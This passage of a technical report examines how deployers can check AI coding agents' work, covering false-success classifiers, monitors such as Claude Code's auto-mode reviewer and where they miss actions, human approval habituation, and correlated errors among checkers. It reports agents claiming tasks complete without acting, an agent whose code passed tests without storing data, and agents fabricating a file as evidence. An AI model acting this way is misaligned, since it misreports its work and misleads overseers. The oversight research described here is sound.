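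Classifiers work less well outside the area they were trained on. Those trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area raised the score to 0.79 to 0.83. False successes made up about 6% of the conversations in Advani's data, so at that rate someone would have to check 800 to 1,600 random conversations to find 50 to 100 of them.

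If a person reviewed the 10% of conversations that the classifier scored as most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. Advani unfairly compares this with 13% for the best model judge. The published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test conversations were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's, so even a perfect judge that flagged one conversation in ten could have found only about 22% of the false successes in its test. The AUROC scores, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a better comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

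The classifier doesn't check whether the reported actions happened. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of verdicts changed, for both classifiers and judges. A classifier may therefore need new examples when the deployer changes models.

On AppWorld, the strongest signs of false success were in the agent's actions. Agents often read data repeatedly, changed nothing and then reported the task complete. A deployer can check the log for this pattern without training a classifier. For example, if the log contains no request to the payment service, the agent can't have issued a refund.

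### When a second model does better

Model reviewers have done better when given more evidence or a narrower question. Anthropic's evaluator found the silent record button by using the finished application, and the separate tester in Hamdi and colleagues' study found errors by trying other loads and shapes. Neither experiment compared its reviewer with one that only read the code, so we don't know how much the extra evidence helped.

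A reviewer can also watch the work in progress. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's current action and its five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and output. The monitor looks for invalid actions, repeated steps and claims that the output doesn't support. When it finds one, it gives the agent advice based on notes from earlier recoveries.

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of the monitor's advice at 200 points where the monitor had decided to advise the agent. They continued each run twice, once with the advice and once without. The monitor judged that the agent recovered in 60.5% of runs with advice and 33.5% without. The final scores are stronger evidence because the monitor did not set them. They were higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in 101. Human readers agreed with 86% of the monitor's decisions about whether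 to intervene.

Both the agent and the monitor used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so a stronger agent might benefit less. On a simulated shopping task, advising the agent without first checking whether it needed help lowered its average score from 0.170 to 0.136.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to review actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, because developers can review the edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model.

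The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it that, for example, the user has already approved a deletion. The harness also withholds tool output, which could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and output, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that users had not authorised.

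The review has two stages. A fast check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, so a slower check re-examines whatever it flags. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but they missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the pull request's history.

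These reviewers have an easier job than the ones on BOBA-Bench because repeated searches show up in a log and a deletion is often visible in the command. A misread requirement is harder to spot. It can produce tidy code and passing tests, so the reviewer needs other evidence of what the code should do. Sentry's monitor might detect an agent searching the same file ten times, but it would probably miss a refund test that uses a stand-in.

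### How people respond to approval prompts

Many harnesses ask a person for permission before a risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users were more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them.

Anthropic had a research company test whether people notice a bad request. While 1,053 paid participants worked on coding tasks in a test environment, one ordinary prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

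Participants refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that recurs without consequences. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands may click "yes" before reading the next one. Tiredness could also contribute.

The participants weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the results, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

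Repeated prompts can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

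### What a prompt shows

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information helps people decide whether to approve an agent's request. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

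Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
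| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last design for the invoice scenario, people saw a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The statement did not include a judgment on whether this broke the user's limit. It was based on a record of the agent's tool calls, not on the agent's own account.

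Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The effect of organising those facts around the consequence is uncertain, because only 20 people used each design. After adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It also did no better than the log when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

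Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. This may be because people look harder when half of the requests are dangerous than when one dangerous request follows many harmless ones. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Approving every step or only irreversible ones

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests during a job, three of them for irreversible actions. Approving every request would take 27 minutes at about 16 seconds each. Asking the person to approve only those three, with prompts that explain the consequences, would take less than two minutes at 33 seconds each. The person would also see the important requests before dozens of routine ones had dulled their attention.

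No experiment described here compares the two policies directly, but asking less often seems better if the harness can identify irreversible actions. Asking less often isn't enough by itself, because participants in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that run scientific workflows. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It needs approval to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, because files there can include the agent's own permission settings. Developers seem to want this kind of selective approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, in which 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive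 code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

Irreversible actions can be hard to identify. A script can hide a deletion, and emailing a file called report.csv looks routine until someone traces where the file came from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable and ask for extra confirmation when it isn't. If the software can't determine this, it should treat the action as irreversible.

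### How people review agents' code

Many changes written by agents get little visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human involvement. People may have read some of the changes with no recorded review without leaving a comment.

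Many pull requests get no visible human review, whether an agent or a person wrote them. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by humans. But about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on changes by people.

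People may spend more effort reviewing AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how individual reviewers changed over seven months, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by about a fifth between people's first and most recent reviews. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

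Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, but the agents' code may also have improved, and the study didn't measure code quality. The drop in comments is consistent with either explanation, because reviewers also comment less when they find fewer faults. The evidence of habituation from approval prompts is stronger because the command was known to be dangerous.

Checking agents' work is also tiring. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) distinguishes the "oversight burden" of checking, repairing and integrating AI output from the "cognitive overload" of sorting through many plausible suggestions. Agents can produce code faster without increasing how much a person can review. The paper draws on eight sources, mostly by practitioners, and does not measure how common either problem is.

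In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often accepted approval prompts for at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Respondents were describing their own habits, and the sample isn't representative of all developers.

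### Giving reviewers something to check

Reviewers should see what changed before they read the agent's account of it. For the refund button, they would first see the test ledger before and after someone presses the button, the changed code and the record of intent. The deployer can put the agent's closing message last or leave it out. Hossain and colleagues' results support showing people more of the underlying facts, and auto mode's reviewer worked better without the agent's explanations. Neither experiment tested this arrangement on finished code, but it takes little effort to try.

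It also helps to ask reviewers specific questions. Answering "Is this change correct?" requires the kind of general verdict that models got wrong on BOBA-Bench. A reviewer can look up the answers to "Does the ledger show one $20 refund?" and "Did the agent change any checkout files?" Software can also answer these without a reviewer, which leaves people more time for questions that need judgement, such as whether the wording on the page would confuse a customer.

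Software can also handle the clear cases among approval requests. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their prompts as a gate that blocked any action it found unsafe or couldn't assess. With one agent, runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest sending the cases the monitor can't assess to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

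People need enough time for the reviews that remain. Gəruslu recommends small, well-defined tasks, fixed periods for review, and a senior reviewer for changes that affect security or the system's overall design. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-examining some changes after a long run of approvals. These suggestions are reasonable but untested. Naming a person who must be able to explain each change also helps. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that reviewers of AI-written changes looked for credible evidence of testing and a person accountable for the code.

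A deployer can measure how well its reviewers work by occasionally giving them a change with a known fault, such as a refund button that reports success without contacting the payment service. Someone must keep the faulty changes out of the live system and record how many the reviewers catch. The test should also include correct changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

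## How several controls combine and what they cost

A shop might test its refund button, have someone review the code and restrict the AI agent's access. It still needs to know how many failures get past these controls and whether adding another would be worth the cost.

### What gets past several checks

Let p be the share of tasks that fail and d_i the share of failures that check i catches. If each check misses failures independently of the others, the share of all tasks that fail unnoticed is:

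p × Π(1 − d_i)

The Π multiplies the terms for all the checks together. Suppose that 5% of tasks fail, a hidden test catches 80% of the failures, and a reviewer catches 50% of those the test misses. Then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5% of tasks fail without being caught.

In practice, different checks often miss the same errors. Suppose the shop wants the gift-card part of a payment to go back to the gift card, but the record of intent leaves this out. The agent sends the whole refund to the customer's bank card. The developer wrote the test from the same record, and the reviewer compares the code with that record, so the test passes and the reviewer approves. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several controls.

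Let β be the share of failures that no check can see, and measure each d_i only on the failures that some check could see. The share of tasks that fail unnoticed becomes:

p[β + (1 − β)Π(1 − d_i)]

With β at 10%, the two checks leave 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.95% of tasks, nearly twice the earlier figure.

| Checks in place (share of visible failures caught) | Unnoticed failures if independent | Unnoticed failures if β = 10% |
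|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 80%, 50% | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| 80%, 50%, 50% | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| 80%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.13% | 0.61% |

The last column never goes below pβ, which is 0.5%, however many such checks the shop adds. With two checks in place, halving β has the same effect as adding a third. With three or more, halving β does more than adding another check.

β is much harder to measure than the catch rates. A deployer can estimate a catch rate by planting faults, but whoever plants a fault already knows to look for that kind. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) measured independent verifiers on 46 planted faults because the agent in the study had produced no faulty program, and it warns that planted faults may not resemble an agent's own. An outside list can reveal some blind spots. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) compared one project's checks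 with four outside references that nobody had consulted while building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 security items. The other 15 show where to look, but they are categories of problem and not failures, so the uncovered 18% isn't an estimate of β.

### Programs that fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do with 27 students at two universities. Without discussing the work with one another, the students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed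 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if each had failed independently at its individual rate. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson had refined the specification in advance and did not blame it for the shared faults, which suggests that some parts of a problem lead different people to make the same mistakes. They cautioned that they had tested one small application, and that voting could still help, even if less than the theory predicted.

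Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the harness, model or language did not eliminate the shared failures.

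Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. Much of that improvement is due to one very poor program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Just under a third of the groups failed on at least one case, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. Voting seems to have removed errors unique to one program but left a shared mistake almost intact.

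### Correlated errors among language models

Models that check other models share some of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

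Adding more judges therefore brings less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on less than one item in the whole set.

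Running the same agent again has a similar limit. On BOBA-Bench, the models completed 51% of chains per attempt. At that rate, eight attempts at a chain would almost never all fail if the attempts were independent and the chains equally hard. But Cuadron and Gupta found that all eight failed on about 29% of chains.

The usual advice is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what this can achieve. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the failures, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

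m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Of the two checks above, the hidden test misses 20% of failures and the reviewer misses 50%. If their misses were independent, 10% of failures would get past both. A correlation of 0.36 raises that to 17.2%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 15.2%.

Those two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' measurements of 15 open-weight models judging whether fixed statements were true. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs within one family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models in a pair accepted a false statement almost as often when they came from different families (8.9%) as when they came from the same one (9.8%). With another way of reading the models' internal activity, the rate was slightly higher for different families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A deployer would probably gain more by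 choosing an accurate checker than by choosing one from another company, although judging short statements is very different from reviewing an agent's code.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, though, while the other two were lenient. A strict judge's false alarms can't coincide with a lenient judge's misses, so the small overall overlap doesn't show that the strict judge would catch what the others let through.

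Different models also fail together when they read the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared tools as examples. Ordinary software is not automatically independent either. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that models increasingly write both the gates and the work the gates check, and that nobody has established whether the two fail independently.

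Checks that draw on different evidence are a more promising way to reduce β. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents writing security software under four checks: mathematical proof, published test answers, exchanges with independently written programs such as OpenSSL, and timing measurements. A proof covers every input but only establishes that the code meets its specification. If the specification describes the protocol incorrectly, an exchange with OpenSSL may reveal the error. The equivalent for the refund button is to compare refunds with the bank's records as well as with the developer's own description.

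### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks fail, and a check catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 10% of good work. It flags 40 failures and 95 of the 950 good tasks, so only about 30% of the 135 flags are real failures. If a developer spends 20 minutes on each flag, the reviews take 45 hours, and nearly 32 of those are spent on good work.

The flags become less informative as the agent improves. With a failure rate of 1%, the same check would produce 8 real flags and 99 false ones, so only 7.5% of the flags would be real. A developer who has learned to expect false alarms may well dismiss the real ones.

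Adding a second check can improve or worsen results, depending on the rule for combining the two. The figures below assume that the second check catches 50% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of good work, and makes errors independently of the first.

| When the harness stops the work | Failures caught (of 50) | Good work flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 40 | 95 | 30% |
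| Either check flags it | 45 | about 180 | 20% |
| Both checks flag it | 20 | about 10 | 68% |

Stopping when either check objects suits actions that nobody can undo. Requiring both, as Claude Code's auto mode does, suits frequent, reversible actions.

Adding a check can also weaken the human review that follows it if reviewers don't have time for the flags it produces. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

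### What a harness improves

Two experiments from 2026 show why the claim that a better harness makes agents more reliable, which vendors and researchers often make, is too broad to act on.

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested whether strict limits make an agent behave the same way every time, which matters in regulated work such as auditing. Two small open-weight models each did two invented tasks 100 times. One was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses. The harness made the agent follow a fixed sequence of steps, allowed one tool per step, checked each output and limited retries. In a later version, the agent also had to submit a plan in a set format, which the harness compared with the permitted steps before any tool could run.

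The table gives the share of runs whose full record matched the most common one.

| Task and model | No limits | First set of limits | Limits and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first set of limits clearly helped in one case and hurt in two. Dhage traced the declines to the wording of the agents' plans. The tools, steps and results were already nearly identical from run to run, but the strict comparison counted plans as different if one said "load_document" and another said "Load Document".

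The plan check reduced measured variation between runs partly by changing what was recorded. Once a plan passed, the harness logged its standard step names instead of the model's own wording, so differences in wording no longer counted. This makes the audit trail cleaner but is little evidence of correctness, because the agents had already succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs. An agent that makes the same mistake every time would also score 100% for consistency. Agents used 15% to 17% fewer tokens with the full harness than without one. Qwen also finished 14% to 25% sooner, while Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, perhaps because its plans needed more retries.

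Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a more capable harness would help agents complete BOBA-Bench's chains of requests. They ran four models on 58 chains with OpenAI's Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and a harness called pi, and compared the results with those from mini-swe-agent, the simple harness used for their main results. None of the 12 combinations of model and harness completed more chains than the same model did with mini-swe-agent. Some completed as many, others lost up to 29 points, and five of the losses were too large to be chance. In 264 cases, a model failed the same chain under both mini-swe-agent and the other harness, and in 139 of these it first failed at the same request.

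The test used only 58 chains with one attempt at each, so it could have missed a real gain of a few points. The result also doesn't cover a harness with an outside check, which raised completion on the same benchmark. The other harnesses rearranged the agent's tools and instructions but gave it no new information about its mistakes.

A harness can raise success rates when failures come from how the agent interacts with its environment. Dhage describes Life-Harness, a system by Xu, Wen and Li that adapts the interface between a model and its tasks. It improved results for most combinations of 18 models and seven rule-governed environments, and a version developed on one small model's runs also worked with 17 other models.

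A deployer told that "the harness" improves reliability should ask which part helped and what it improved. Repeatable logs, completed tasks and fewer hidden failures are different benefits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works, finds that improvements in one layer of a system often don't improve the final result. To check whether a component helps, a deployer can remove it and run the evaluation again. Documentation is a poor substitute for this test. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 7 on which no agent can rise above 2 until its safety controls have worked in actual runs.

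### Several agents under one owner

Controls interact more when one company runs several agents. Suppose the shop has one agent that plans changes, one that writes code, several that review it and two that handle customers and payments. Reid and colleagues describe how such systems fail even when each agent works well alone. The table applies some of the failures and controls they describe to the shop.

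| Failure | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | The plan leaves out partial refunds, and the other agents build and test the incomplete plan | Check the finished button against the original request |
| Unclear handoff | One agent writes "refund 20", and the next reads it as cents | Pass a form with required fields for amount and currency |
| False consensus | Reviewing agents see each other's votes and agree on a wrong verdict | Collect each vote before revealing the others |
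| Borrowed authority | The customer agent, which can't issue refunds, asks the payment agent to do it | Check at the moment of payment that a person authorised it |
| Orphaned subagent | The developer stops the main agent, but its subagent keeps sending refunds | Stop subagents with their parent and give them a time limit |

In a public experiment called AI Village, agents shared a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a plausible name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The models came from different developers, but they all had the same false evidence. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, might have ended the search sooner.

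Reid and colleagues chose their controls from existing research and did not test them together. They recommend testing the assembled system by corrupting a handoff or switching off an agent to see whether the others contain the error. They also suggest asking first whether a fixed sequence of steps could do the job without autonomous agents. The companies they consulted rarely connected agents deliberately, except for coding agents that start their own helpers.

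### A budget for one shop

Suppose the shop gives a coding agent 100 jobs a month, ten of which affect payments. Without checks, 5% of jobs fail unnoticed. Each unnoticed failure costs the shop $500 on an ordinary job and $5,000 on a payment job, including repairs to later work built on the failed job. A developer's time costs $1 a minute, and β is 10%. These figures are invented to show how to make the choice, and a deployer should substitute its own.

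The shop should first restrict the agent's access and keep backups under a separate account. Suppose this takes a day to set up and an hour a month to maintain, and the limits wrongly stop three jobs a month for 15 minutes each. The first year would then cost $1,740. These controls don't reduce the 5% failure rate. But if each job has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying data worth $50,000, the expected loss over a year's 1,200 jobs is $6,000, and one such loss could close the business. The shop can add written rules at the same time, since they cost only a few cents per job.

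Hidden failures cause an expected loss of $25 on an ordinary job and $250 on a payment job. A hidden test that catches 80% of visible failures catches 72% of all failures, which saves $18 per ordinary job or $180 per payment job. The test costs about $12.60 per job if it takes ten minutes to write and flags 10% of good work, with each flag taking 20 minutes of a developer's time.

The other three rows show what each control would save if it were the only one the shop added to the test. The second model has the error rates that Claude Opus 5.5 had as a reviewer on BOBA-Bench.

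| Control | Cost per job | Work delayed | Saving, ordinary job | Saving, payment job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test | $12.60 | 13% of jobs, most of them sound | $18 | $180 |
| A colleague who knows the refund rules corrects the record, halving β | $5 | Every job, until the colleague is free | $1 | $10 |
| A second model reviews the code | $1.50 plus the model's fee | 8% of jobs, nearly all sound | $1 | $10 |
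| A developer reviews the code and catches half of the remaining visible failures | $20 | Every job, until the developer is free | $2.25 | $22.50 |

At these prices, the shop should test every job and add no other controls for ordinary ones. For payment jobs, it should add the colleague and the second model. With those two in place, the developer's review would save only about $18, less than it costs, even though it looks worthwhile in the table. A slightly larger possible loss would reverse that decision. The shop should still have a person approve anything it can't undo.

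This set of checks costs about $1,330 a month plus model fees and reduces the expected loss from hidden failures from $4,750 to about $1,120. It also delays about 13 jobs a month while a developer investigates a failed test, and nine or ten of those jobs turn out to be fine.

Running the cheapest checks first keeps these costs down. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a project whose 15 fixed checks of structure and syntax are free and take seconds, while later layers need a language model. Jarmak similarly recommends using the simplest mechanism that can catch each kind of error.

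Repairs need a limit as well. On BOBA-Bench, one repair round after each failed request raised Claude Opus 5.5's median use from 217 to 234 model calls per chain, and GLM-5.3's from 560 to 684. When Cuadron and Gupta allowed GPT-5.6 up to eight rounds, the faults it repaired took a median of 16.5 calls, while those it never repaired took 78. The shop could stop after two or three rounds and pass the job to a developer.

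The shop should redo the calculation whenever it changes models. If the failure rate fell to 1%, a new test would save $3.60 on an ordinary job but still cost about $12, so it would no longer pay to write one. To measure the rate, someone has to audit jobs that passed every check, using evidence the checks didn't use. A small audit can be misleading, though. If 1.4% of approved jobs are wrong, an audit of 50 has about an even chance of finding nothing, and the shop would need about 300 clean results to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%.

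## Failures that these controls do not reach

Suppose the refund button has passed every check in the shop's budget. A manager uses it to refund a $4,000 order, and the owner is furious because she expected to approve any refund that large. Nobody had told the developer about this requirement, since no refund had ever come close to that amount. The agent, the test and the reviewer all relied on the same record of intent, which didn't include the requirement, so more checks against that record would not have helped.

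### What a passed check takes for granted

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain such failures by separating what people want from what a check can see. A check compares a program P with written requirements R, under a set of assumptions M about the conditions in which the program will run. The program is ready for release when:

E(P, R, M) = pass

E is the whole acceptance procedure, including tests and reviews. But people care about whether the program does what they intend in the real world. R is only a partial record of their intent, and M is a simplified picture of the world. (M stands for "model", but it has nothing to do with language models.) A program can therefore pass and still fail its users because of any of these gaps:

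| Gap | What fails to match | Example for the refund button |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | What people want and what they wrote down | The owner wants to approve refunds over $1,000, but the record doesn't mention it |
| Model gap | Real conditions and the conditions the check assumes | The payment service's test system accepts any number of requests, but the real one refuses more than 100 a minute |
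| Evaluation gap | The written requirement and what the check enforces | The record bans refunds above the amount paid, but no test tries two $15 refunds on a $20 order |

Krentsel and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't save the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the pattern's starting point and recalculated each value when a test requested it. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever values users supply, which was a requirement gap. The test values were also unlike real ones, which was a model gap. Better test data would have narrowed the model gap, but the requirement would still have been missing.

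Better checking can close only the evaluation gap. For example, the shop can add a test with two $15 refunds. A mathematical proof can cover every case if the requirements and assumptions are fixed, and engineers have written such proofs for real systems such as the seL4 operating-system kernel.

### Why the other gaps stay open

People can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. They also discover what they want by using the product. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who realises only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval. Nobody can judge every possible case in advance, so a program trained to predict people's judgements could match all the past ones and still be wrong about a new case.

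The gap between a model and the real world remains because reasoning from a set of assumptions can't reveal what they leave out. Adding detail to the model helps, but it can't show that nothing important is missing. Real-world testing avoids the model's simplifications, but some conditions, such as large outages, are too costly or dangerous to stage, and results can become outdated as the world changes.

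Engineers can close both gaps when the task is narrow enough. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so engineers can state and check its arithmetic completely. That check covers only the arithmetic, so the circuit could still be too slow or use too much power. Calculating the amount of a refund is similarly narrow, unlike deciding whether a customer deserves one.

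This argument shows that nobody can be certain the gaps are closed, but neither it nor the benchmarks show how large the gaps are. Cuadron and Gupta state that BOBA-Bench tests whether code passes fixed tests, not whether it does what a user intended. Its requests also went through several rounds of correction before any agent received them. A developer's one-line request isn't corrected this way, so failures caused by wrong requests would add to those the benchmark measures.

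More capable agents may recognise common omissions, but Krentsel and colleagues expect the rare ones to remain. For example, an agent might know how to delete data but overlook whether it should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. If a shop restored last month's database to recover lost orders, it could also bring back the accounts of customers who had asked it to erase their data. Someone at the shop has to decide what should happen to those accounts, because ordinary deletions don't show what to do after a restore.

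### Asking questions and releasing gradually

A deployer can narrow the requirement gap by having the agent ask questions. Before release, the agent can look for cases where two reasonable readings of the record lead to different results, and ask which is correct. After release, it can send a person unfamiliar cases, such as the first four-figure refund after thousands below $100. If nobody is available to answer, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to reversible actions.

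After a failure, the team should work out whether to change the program, the requirements, the assumptions or the check. After the $4,000 refund, for example, patching the button would fix only that button, while adding the approval limit to the record and writing a test for it would also protect later work.

Releasing a change to a few users first limits the harm from whatever the team missed, but a short trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one refund in 200 and the trial covers 20 refunds, the chance of seeing it at least once is only:

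1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.10

The trial would need about 600 refunds to raise that chance to 95%, and someone would still have to recognise the fault.

Software can also monitor the assumptions behind a check. For example, if the shop were alerted when the real payment service started refusing requests, it would know that its test system no longer resembled the real one. Such monitors can miss the same things the record leaves out, so people should review them and add other sources of evidence.

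### Harm without a broken part

Some harm appears only when parts that work correctly on their own interact. Suppose one of the shop's agents marks a parcel as lost when the carrier hasn't scanned it for seven days, and another refunds lost parcels. Both work well for months. In December, the carrier falls behind on scanning, and the shop starts refunding parcels that arrive a day or two later, even though each agent has followed its instructions exactly.

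*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) explains that common methods of risk analysis can miss this. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a bad outcome to the parts whose failure could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail. An analyst who examined the two agents separately would find that both did their jobs. Fault trees also assume an identifiable event that starts the failure, and a gradual change may not have one.

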